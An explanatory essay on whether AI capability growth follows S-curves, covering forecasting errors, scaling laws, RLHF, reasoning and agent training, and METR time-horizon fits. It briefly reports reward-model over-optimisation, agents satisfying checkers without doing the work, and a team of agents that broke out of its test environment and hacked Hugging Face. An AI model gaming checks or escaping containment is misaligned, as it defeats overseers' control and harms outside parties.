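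The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis compared technologies across industries. Their working paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution: Strategic Law or Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?* (2004), uses performance data for 23 technologies. In an article the following year, they reported on 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance typically stood still for a long time, jumped, and stood still again. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, and the performance curves of others never crossed, whereas the usual theory predicts that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead.

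These results contradict the idea that each technology follows a single S-curve, but not the idea that progress comes in bursts. This matters to forecasters because, on a single S-curve, a long flat stretch after a steep rise means that the technology has little improvement left. A technology that improves in irregular steps may instead be about to jump again, with no new technology involved.

In a larger study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues tried to predict the steps for 25 technologies in six markets, using an average of about 32 years of data per technology. Their model, Step And Wait, estimates how large a technology's next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive, from facts such as when the technology appeared, how many rivals it has and how long its earlier waits were. They compared it with eight other models, including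 exponential growth, the logistic curve and two other S-shaped curves, the Bass and Gompertz models.

The Step And Wait model predicted better than the traditional models. Moore's law and Kryder's law, a similar rule for magnetic storage, did not hold across markets, or even for every technology within one market. Newer technologies improved faster than older ones. Technologies with many past steps tended to improve in smaller steps at shorter intervals, while those with long waits between steps continued to improve in large steps. Where there was more competition, steps were smaller and waits were longer, perhaps because rival technologies split limited money and researchers.

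Sood and colleagues were testing their own model, which is a reason for some caution, but they tried to make the comparison fair by building versions of the S-curve models that could use the same background facts. Companies also sometimes hold back a product until it suits them to sell it, so a flat line followed by a jump may reflect the timing of product launches more than progress in the laboratory. This matters less to a buyer than to someone judging whether research has stalled.

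### Forecasts of levelling off, and of endless growth

Even when growth must eventually slow, forecasters often expect it to slow too soon. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The projection implied average growth of about 12% a year, while the actual rate was around 40%. Astral Codex Ten points out that successive editions of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* assumed yearly installations were about to level off, but installations kept rising.

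The IEA presents these figures as scenarios that depend on stated policies, not as forecasts, which partly excuses the gap. Governments did more than the scenarios assumed, and panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, so each year's sales helped create demand for the next. A projection with constant yearly installations leaves out that feedback. It would have been reasonable to expect the feedback to weaken eventually, but there was no evidence in 2009 that it had begun to.

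Astral Codex Ten uses birth rates to illustrate the same mistake with a falling curve. United Nations demographers have repeatedly projected that declines would soon slow or stop in countries where they then continued. In 2019, for example, they projected that South Korea would have about 1.1 births per woman in the early 2020s, almost unchanged from the late 2010s. The actual rate was 0.84 in 2020 and 0.72 in 2023. It rose to 0.75 in 2024, so the curve may have flattened at about two-thirds of the projected level.

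Errors in the other direction are just as easy to find. *Making AI Inevitable* describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In aviation, 26 airlines had reserved delivery positions by 1969 for 122 of Boeing's planned supersonic airliners, which were to fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. Congress ended the funding in 1971, and Boeing never completed one. Even with their own money at stake, the airlines had expected aircraft speeds to keep rising as they had for more than half a century, when that trend was about to end.

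Solar power and supersonic travel misled forecasters for different reasons. The solar projections paid too little attention to a process that was strengthening itself, whereas the airlines paid too little attention to costs that rose faster than the benefits. Neither mistake would have been visible in the shape of the curve up to that point. (How quickly such errors grow with the length of a forecast is a separate, statistical matter.)

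### Why some series continued

Physical limits ended progress in individual technologies more reliably than in a whole series. Propellers and vacuum tubes both reached their limits, but aircraft and computers kept improving by other means. The airspeed record later stopped rising, even though a rocket plane had already flown twice as fast. Knowing the physics of the current technology helps predict when its progress will flatten, but is little help in predicting whether anyone will pay for another.

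Demand does more to explain that. Cheaper computing created new uses, including payrolls, telephones and AI, so the total market grew even as the price of each calculation collapsed. Nails became so cheap that they stopped mattering to the economy, although their falling price first made a new kind of house possible, with a light timber frame that needs many nails. Making flights even faster saved passengers less time than earlier gains had, at a higher price. Chipmakers could raise money for ever more expensive factories because customers kept buying more chips, but there was no comparable demand for an airliner faster than Concorde.

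Successor technologies were usually known years before they took over. About 11 years passed between the demonstration of the transistor and the broad move to transistor computers, and 15 between Whittle's patent application and the first official speed record by a jet. Wire nails took more than a decade to go from their first American patent to large-scale production. Midway through one of these intervals, an informed observer could have named the next technology and said roughly what it would improve, which is the kind of knowledge the foresight claim requires.

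Several technologies that looked promising in the 1970s never replaced silicon chips or disk drives. IBM was developing computers based on Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that were expected to be much faster than silicon, and several companies expected magnetic bubble memory to replace disk drives. IBM ended its programme in 1983, and most makers of bubble memory left the business in the same decade. Neither failure interrupted the progress of computing, because silicon chips and disk drives kept improving for many more years than the backers of their replacements had expected.

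## Which methods have carried AI forward, and why does each one lose force?

Some of the main ideas behind modern AI existed long before they produced major results, as did the transistor and the jet engine. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which developers still use to train neural networks, but these networks came to dominate the field only after 2012. Since then developers have added the transformer, large-scale pretraining, training on human ratings, reasoning training with more test-time compute, and the training of agents in simulated workplaces. These methods have different limits, and some of those limits have little to do with whether the method still works.

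### Deep learning and the transformer

A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, each using the output of the layer before. When the final output is wrong, backpropagation works backward through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, so the training program can adjust each one to reduce it.

According to 80,000 Hours, the insights dated from the 1970s and 1980s and succeeded once researchers could combine them with enough data and computing power. Researchers had both by 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to name the objects in photographs. Their network had learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures in about six days on two graphics chips. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for 15% of the test pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

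People had labelled all of those pictures by hand. A larger network needed more labels, and a new task usually needed a new set of them, so progress depended on how much labelling someone would pay for. Text doesn't need labelling by hand, because each word can serve as the label for the words before it. But most language networks of the time processed a passage one word at a time and kept a running summary, which tended to lose whatever came early in a long passage. They were also slow to train, because graphics chips can do thousands of calculations at once, and a network that must finish one word before starting the next leaves much of that capacity idle.

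Researchers at Google removed both obstacles in 2017 with the transformer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it calculates how relevant the other tokens in the passage are and blends in information from the relevant ones. During training, it can do this for the whole passage at once.

The transformer compares pairs of tokens, and a passage ten times as long contains a hundred times as many pairs. Very long documents therefore take a lot of computation to process, though engineers have found ways to reduce it. The transformer's more basic limit is that a company can switch to it only once. After that, further gains have to come from what the company does with it.

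### Scaled pretraining

OpenAI scaled up its language models from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2, in 2019, to 175 billion in GPT-3 a year later. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 as able to pick up a task from a few examples. Neither model was specially trained to do these things. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text could teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily.

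Returns to pretraining follow a scaling law, which in its usual form is:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and C is the computing power used for training. E is the floor, the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, however large. Researchers estimate the constants a and b from experiments. A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 implies that b is about 0.15, so each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the gap between the loss and the floor.

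Suppose the gap is 0.25. Ten times the computing power brings it down to 0.175, a hundred times to 0.12, and a thousand times to 0.086. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and reduces the loss by less. People often say that scaling laws give equal gains each time computing power is multiplied by the same amount, which is roughly true over a short range. Either way, progress stays steady only while spending grows by a constant percentage. If a company's training budget stops growing at that rate, its gains from scale shrink even though the scaling law still holds.

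Pretraining also uses up text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers make the best use of a given computing budget by increasing parameters and text in equal proportion. The compute needed depends on the product of the two, so a run a hundred times larger needs ten times as much text. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows more than fourfold a year, so the need for text roughly doubles every year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. That same year, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, which is between four and five doublings from the amount used for Llama 3.

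Developers can stretch the supply of text by reusing it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text up to four times and learn almost as much as it would from fresh text. Models can also write new text, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that synthetic data still does not replace real data in pretraining. The shortage therefore takes effect gradually, as developers spend more on each additional token and models learn less from it.

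### Training on human ratings

A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always help the user. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses this problem. Raters compare several of the model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. They then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

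This training had a large effect for its cost. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

RLHF loses force because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement. Early in training, answers that score better usually are better. Later, the model increasingly finds answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human raters and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a smaller reward model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell.

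Better raters and more ratings delay the peak, but people are expensive and cannot reliably rank two proofs they don't understand. RLHF improved models at many tasks at once, as a general-purpose method should, but it doesn't clearly meet the other half of the definition, because extra computing power does little without better judgements to learn from.

### Reasoning training

Reasoning training replaces the rater's opinion with a check on the answer. According to 80,000 Hours, this did not seem to work before 2023. Models made too many mistakes per step, so long chains of reasoning went wrong, and training had nothing to reward when a model never reached the right answer. Epoch AI, writing when the first reasoning models were new, adds that asking the original GPT-4 to think for longer gave sharply diminishing returns. Attempts to borrow search techniques from game-playing programs had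 been only modestly successful.

Once base models were right often enough, a very simple training procedure was enough to improve their reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by rewarding only correct final answers, not good intermediate steps. The model still began to reconsider its work, backtrack from errors and weigh several hypotheses. In 2023, GPT-4 scored only slightly better than guesswork on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that non-experts mostly get wrong even after half an hour of web searching. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 reached about 70%, roughly the level of people with doctorates in the relevant fields.

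The method needs answers that a computer can check quickly. Epoch AI contrasts a mathematical proof, which software can verify, with a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where each attempt may take minutes. Video editing is hard for a similar reason, because someone with taste has to look at the result. Models can partly replace that person, since recognising a good strategy is often easier than inventing one, but this brings back the problem of an imperfect judge.

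Even when answers are checked perfectly, a model learns little from problems that are too easy or too hard for it. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, developers must generate about a thousand chains of reasoning to get one success. If it solves the problem every time, there is nothing left to reinforce. Pretraining, by comparison, corrects the model at every token.

Developers' budgets also limit how long reasoning training can keep growing quickly. When reasoning models appeared, developers were spending very little on this stage. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, when leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining a single model. A company could therefore multiply its reasoning training many times by moving money within its existing budget. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now takes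 the majority of training compute. If so, little further growth can come from moving money this way.

In this invented example, a company's total training compute triples every year:

| Year | Total training compute | Share for reasoning | Compute for reasoning | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 30-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 60% | 540 | 18-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 60% | 1,620 | 3-fold |
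| 4 | 8,100 | 60% | 4,860 | 3-fold |

If every tenfold increase in reasoning compute adds 10 points to a score, the score rises by 15 points in the first year, 13 in the second, and 5 in each year after that. The return to each tenfold increase stays the same throughout, although on a chart the slowdown looks like a method reaching its ceiling. Raising reasoning's share of compute from 60% to 100% would give only a one-time increase of less than a factor of two.

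The actual shares are hard to check. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations of several of their largest systems, and 80,000 Hours does not give a source for its figure. But the growth will almost certainly slow, because no share of a budget can keep growing tenfold.

### Thinking for longer

Reasoning training also made test-time compute more valuable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can think for longer before it goes wrong. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4o could think usefully for the equivalent of about one human minute, and o1 for about an hour. OpenAI said that its models produced over 100 billion tokens on the way to their claimed solution of a Millennium problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A person thinking nonstop at 300 tokens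 a minute would take more than 600 years to produce that many. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million, the same as the prize.

A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for thinking with every answer. If it spends $1 billion on training and the model gives 10 billion answers, training adds 10 cents to each. If the model thinks a hundred times longer, each answer that cost 1 cent costs $1. Few questions are worth that, but for those that are, the extra thinking can be a bargain. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone might pay $100,000 today for an answer that a model two years later would give for $1. In such cases, the extra computing used for thinking, called test-time compute, mostly gives people earlier access to an ability that later models would have had anyway.

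Making many attempts also helps less when nobody can recognise the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The most common of ten answers will often be wrong, and the most common of a thousand almost certainly will be.

Developers can avoid some of the repeated computation by training the next model on answers that the current one reached slowly. The new model then gives nearly the same answers at once and can use its own thinking time to go further. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go in a similar way, without learning from human games. But Go has rules that settle who won. When a question has no clear answer, a model that learns from its own long deliberations may only become more confident in its mistakes.

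### Agents and simulated work

An agent works in a loop. It makes a plan, uses a tool such as a web browser or a code editor, records the result, and revises the plan until it completes the task or stops. Developers now train agents in simulated workplaces called environments. An environment might contain a copy of a software project with a bug, and a program that tests whether the agent has fixed it. The agent attempts the task many times, and the training program reinforces whatever led to success. According to 80,000 Hours, better environments have been a major source of recent progress.

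The main obstacle is that errors compound. Even finding and booking a suitable hotel takes tens of steps. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Length at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
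| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. For a user with a 20-step task, though, the first tenfold cut makes a useless agent useful, and the second makes a good agent somewhat better. This may be why opinions changed abruptly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make agents work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

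The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because real agents can notice and undo mistakes. An agent that gets 90% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors is as good as one that gets 99% right the first time.

In another respect, the formula is too optimistic. If every step carried the same risk, an agent could do tasks about three times as long at a 50% success rate as at 80%. METR's figures for the leading models are over 16 hours at 50% and two or three hours at 80%, a ratio of at least five. One plausible reason is that some tasks contain a step that the model nearly always gets wrong, and small improvements on the other steps won't be enough for it to complete those tasks.

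Longer tasks also make training slower. An agent that needs ten minutes to fix a bug can make 144 attempts in a day, while one working on a week-long project gets one result a week. Developers can run many copies in parallel, but they pay for each one. They must also write a checker for every environment, and an agent that satisfies the checker without doing the work earns the same reward as one that does it.

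Developers may already be using another method, which is to train models to work together in groups. Epoch AI predicted this in that early article on reasoning models, on the grounds that organisations get more done by hiring. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours was reporting that the most recent training had focused on reinforcing cooperation, and that teams of thousands of agents could now work together. One such team broke out of its test environment and hacked a real company, Hugging Face.

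### Does pretraining still pay?

New methods have not simply replaced pretraining, but in November 2026 Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) came close to concluding that they had. Its panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists as the panel's first conclusion that scaling, meaning ever more computing power and data, drove the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and test-time compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel expects the next stage of progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

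Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, is evidence on the other side. 80,000 Hours says it scored well above the trend on a composite of benchmarks, and that the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. That explanation was inferred by people outside the company. Anthropic will also have improved its reinforcement learning between models, and benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of more pretraining.

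OpenAI's disclosure is more direct, because it concerns base models before any later training. The company tracks log-perplexity, another name for the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text unseen in training, and p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its own internal code. Its newest models score below 0.8, and the one that began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

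The fall was far from steady. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. On this reading, the insiders who complained in late 2024 that pretraining had stalled were right about OpenAI, but people who concluded that the method was exhausted were wrong. The curve looks more like the long waits and sudden steps that Sood and Tellis found in other technologies than like a single S. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power.

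Some of the flat stretch may come from the measurement. thezvi reports a concern that the chart does not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If the newer models use fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the predictions improve. Correcting for that would make the plateau less flat but leave the later fall in place, since the fall occurred among models that came after the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but concedes that there is little test data. Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its own MAI-2 base model on the same test set with the same tokens, close to the value for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though this cannot confirm how OpenAI's own models progressed.

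OpenAI and the AI100 panel disagree less than headlines suggest. Lower loss shows that pretraining is getting better, but not that more computing power and data are the cause. Some of the improvement probably came from smarter algorithms, which the panel expects to matter next. Limits on data or money also make each gain more expensive but not impossible. Stanford HAI, the institute that hosts AI100, finds that training compute has continued to rise. The panel's claim is sound as a description of rising costs, but OpenAI's figures are strong evidence against reading it to mean that pretraining has ended.

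Whether lower loss caused the new abilities is less clear. As thezvi points out, everything at OpenAI was improving at the same time, so a new base model may not fully explain a leap in mathematics. OpenAI concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. A scaling law may therefore predict loss well but be of little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

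We also can't tell from the loss when pretraining is close to its limit, because nobody knows how low the loss can go. OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears its minimum, while ever smaller reductions correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That may be right, but then a flattening curve would be compatible with both exhaustion and rapid progress.

### Counting waves

Another way to look for S-curves is to fit them to the whole history of the field, as Guangyin Jin and colleagues did in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025). They modelled AI's development as a sum of several logistic curves and fitted the model to historical counts of AI systems, with counts of AI papers as a cross-check. According to their fit, the current wave was growing fastest in about 2024, and technologies based on deep learning will decline from around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental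 innovation arrives.

Counts of papers and models are a poor guide to capability. A count gives the paper that introduced the transformer the same weight as one that adjusts it slightly. The number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, according to 80,000 Hours, but much of that growth comes from more people entering the field. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, but if a few companies put their money into fewer, larger models, the total would fall while the best model improved faster. Companies that stop publishing their research would also appear to be slowing down.

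A formula with a fixed number of S-curves guarantees a final plateau, as in the theorem by Ge and colleagues, so fitting it to data can only estimate when that plateau would come. Measures of capability itself, which accelerated after 2024, are better evidence of the timing.

### How separate are the methods?

Developers could not have used most of these methods in a different order, because they build on earlier ones. Reasoning training needs a base model that sometimes reaches the right answer, and agents need a model that reasons reliably enough to complete tasks that take dozens of steps. OpenAI says it pursued reasoning models because GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning.

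Reasoning training can also improve models that never go through it. When a reasoning model solves a problem and a computer confirms the answer, the worked solution becomes good training text of a kind that is rare on the internet. Epoch AI noticed that the version of xAI's Grok-3 without reasoning did well on a recent mathematics exam, and took this as a sign that it had learned from the output of reasoning models. If so, a forecaster who tried to credit each point of improvement to one method would have to count that gain twice or divide it arbitrarily.

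The methods also compete for the same chips. When companies shifted computing power from pretraining to newer methods, they helped flatten pretraining's curve. Forecasters who model AI progress as a sum or product of S-curves usually leave this out and assume that each method's curve is independent of the others.

Pachocki goes furthest in denying that the methods are separate. In his simplified description, pretraining creates a model's intelligence, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw out abilities the model already has. On this view, progress follows one long curve, and the later methods determine how much of the model's ability users see. Epoch AI gave reinforcement learning a larger role, arguing that it has much more potential than training on human text to take models past human performance.

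OpenAI's own chart is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's view. If the flat stretch is real, the company's base models barely changed for almost three years, while its products went from near-chance scores on GPQA to the level of people with doctorates. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning brings a "drastic increase in capabilities" that perplexity does not capture. Reasoning training had its own curve in those years, even though it could not have begun without GPT-4.

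The ceiling on reasoning training was not fixed, however. It stalls on problems that a model never solves, but a better base model occasionally solves some of them, which is enough for learning to resume. Besides the direct gain from better pretraining in 2026, the improvement probably gave reasoning and agent training new problems to learn from, at a time when each might otherwise have been closer to levelling off.

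## Can measurements show where on the curve AI now stands?

If forecasters knew how far each method had climbed its S-curve, they could estimate roughly how much improvement it had left. A natural first step is to check whether measured capabilities have been improving faster or slower over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

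### Faster since 2024

Epoch AI's researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the earliest results, recorded how badly it predicted the next six months of results, then added one more data point and repeated the process. A flexible curve can easily match the results it was fitted to, so its errors on later results are a fairer test.

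On three of the four measures, progress from 2023 onwards sped up rather than following a single straight line. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. For the time horizon, where the lines are fitted to logarithms, that would cut a doubling time of eight months to roughly three to four. Several curves that accelerate continuously did nearly as well on particular measures, so Epoch AI does not give a precise rate. It also warns that "reasoning" is a loose label. Over the same few months, companies began using more test-time compute and reinforcement learning, and their models began writing out long chains of working.

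The start of a new S-curve should look like a jump followed by a steeper line. But none of the eight curves had a ceiling, so none could be used to estimate how much of the steep stretch was left, though two could have shown a slowdown as a gentler slope.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, rose in a straight line with no sign of a break. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. Software can score WeirdML answers, so if the exception is real, progress on a task does not speed up just because its answers are easy to check, and the task may also have to resemble the models' training.

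Nobody has yet shown a comparable speed-up on work that is hard to check. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and where reasoning training works best. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin repeats a list from METR's own paper of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every answer, the model never deals with other agents, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. This is too strong, because programming is a large field of knowledge work, but his list is a good reason not to assume that progress on other work has sped up equally. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real tasks.

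METR's own estimates show the same change of pace as Epoch AI's. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting date, and the highest rate comes from the shortest period of data. Most later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

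*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* says time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and now grow about tenfold a year. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. This prediction is based on the budget limit on reasoning training, not on the shape of the curve.

### A fit that put the inflection point in the past

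Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In an appendix, they considered an S-curve but found that its inflection point would lie far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's later data and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. They used 15 models that had each been the best available, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

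The two results differ so much partly because the researchers measured error differently. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon itself and minimised the squared error in minutes. Suppose the curve predicts 4 minutes for an old model whose horizon is 2 minutes, and 132 minutes for a new model whose horizon is 120. The squared errors are 4 and 144, so a 10% miss on the new model counts 36 times as much as a 100% miss on the old one. If the errors in the logarithm were squared instead, the old model's miss would count about 53 times as much as the new one's.

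A curve fitted in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. In Ge and colleagues' data, progress measured in minutes was roughly a straight line from o1-preview, in September 2024, onward. A logistic curve is straightest around its inflection point, so the fit put that point in the middle of the straight stretch.

METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. If an estimate may be off by a factor of two, a 2-minute horizon could be anything from 1 to 4 minutes, and a 160-minute horizon anything from 80 to 320. Squared error in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the results with the largest errors in minutes. There is still a case for working in minutes, since a company that wants to hand over eight-hour jobs cares about the horizon in hours rather than its logarithm.

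The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the logistic typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues concede this comparison is unfair, because METR never tried to minimise errors in minutes. They also measured the errors on the same 15 models they had used for the fit, so the figures don't show how well either curve predicts.

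Their second fit splits capability into a base model and reasoning, the two technologies whose product Theorem 3.1 generalises. It uses the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, which avoids the problem with squared minutes. It puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. But these dates depend on how the fit divides progress between the two, which the data barely constrain. Almost every model in the set after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and for those METR measured only the combined result. Faster progress in base models and slower progress in reasoning could have produced nearly the same horizons. OpenAI's figures for its own base models also conflict with the November 2024 date, because they show the steepest improvement in 2026, more than a year later.

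### What the next models did

The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours on the version of the test that Ge and colleagues used. Their single curve had its inflection point in that period, so it implied a ceiling of about four hours. METR had already estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in Ge and colleagues' data.

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report in The Decoder, gives a later estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

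In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranked the Wharton team's paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, ahead of the solar and birth-rate projections. He reproduced a chart on which the next model released sat far above the paper's curve. The curve still fits poorly after allowing for uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6. METR recalculated the model's time horizon without any publicly available tasks and with corrections for noise in the task lengths, and the lowest result was still 5 hours 9 minutes.

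METR's original exponential also predicted too little growth. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon should have grown by about a quarter in the ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but METR's estimates rose about 2.5-fold. The two-part model was also too low, because its projections were similar to the exponential's until about July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time would have taken the horizon to six or seven hours. Ge and colleagues criticised the exponential trend, but extrapolating it would have produced a smaller underestimate than theirs.

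This partly supports their stated aim, which was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, not "to establish a rigorous forecast" of their own. They also called continued exponential growth plausible. But their abstract went further, denying that the data supported exponential growth even over short periods. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML repeats the disclaimer under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. A reader who saw only that title would reasonably take it as a claim about where progress stood.

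METR changed its test between the old results and the new ones. Ge and colleagues used version 1.0, which had 170 tasks, while version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228. METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, altered or removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and switched testing software. When it re-estimated 14 models, their horizons changed somewhat. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. After all these changes, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 53 minutes, only 4 minutes above the original estimate, so the new version probably doesn't explain the jump to 12 hours.

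### Four curves through the same points

Even without a change of version, the data would be consistent with very different futures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis of version 1.1, using results up to GPT-5.2. It treats METR's tasks as exam questions, estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. It then models ability over time as following one of four paths. On the linear path, the horizon grows exponentially. On the quadratic path, and in practice on the power-law path, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. On the saturating path, ability levels off.

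All four fit about equally well, but they give very different dates for a horizon of one month:

| Path of ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating | Almost never | |

The linear and quadratic curves give dates ten months apart, or 31 months apart for a horizon of 125 years. Another curve in the analysis becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data hardly changed the initial guess of that date.

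The reanalysis appears to count all of the roughly 730 hours in a month, not the 167 or so that a person works. If it counted only working hours, the linear path, with its doubling time of 4.3 months, would reach a month of work about nine months earlier, around the end of 2027.

The saturating curve can match the past because its ceiling applies to ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. In the middle half of its rise, a logistic curve differs from a straight line by at most about 2.5% of its full height. If the full height is 20 doublings, enough to go from one second to about 290 hours, then 2.5% is half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, well within METR's margin of error. A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart could therefore be the middle of an S-curve. Ge and colleagues took the same view of a straight line on a scale of minutes.

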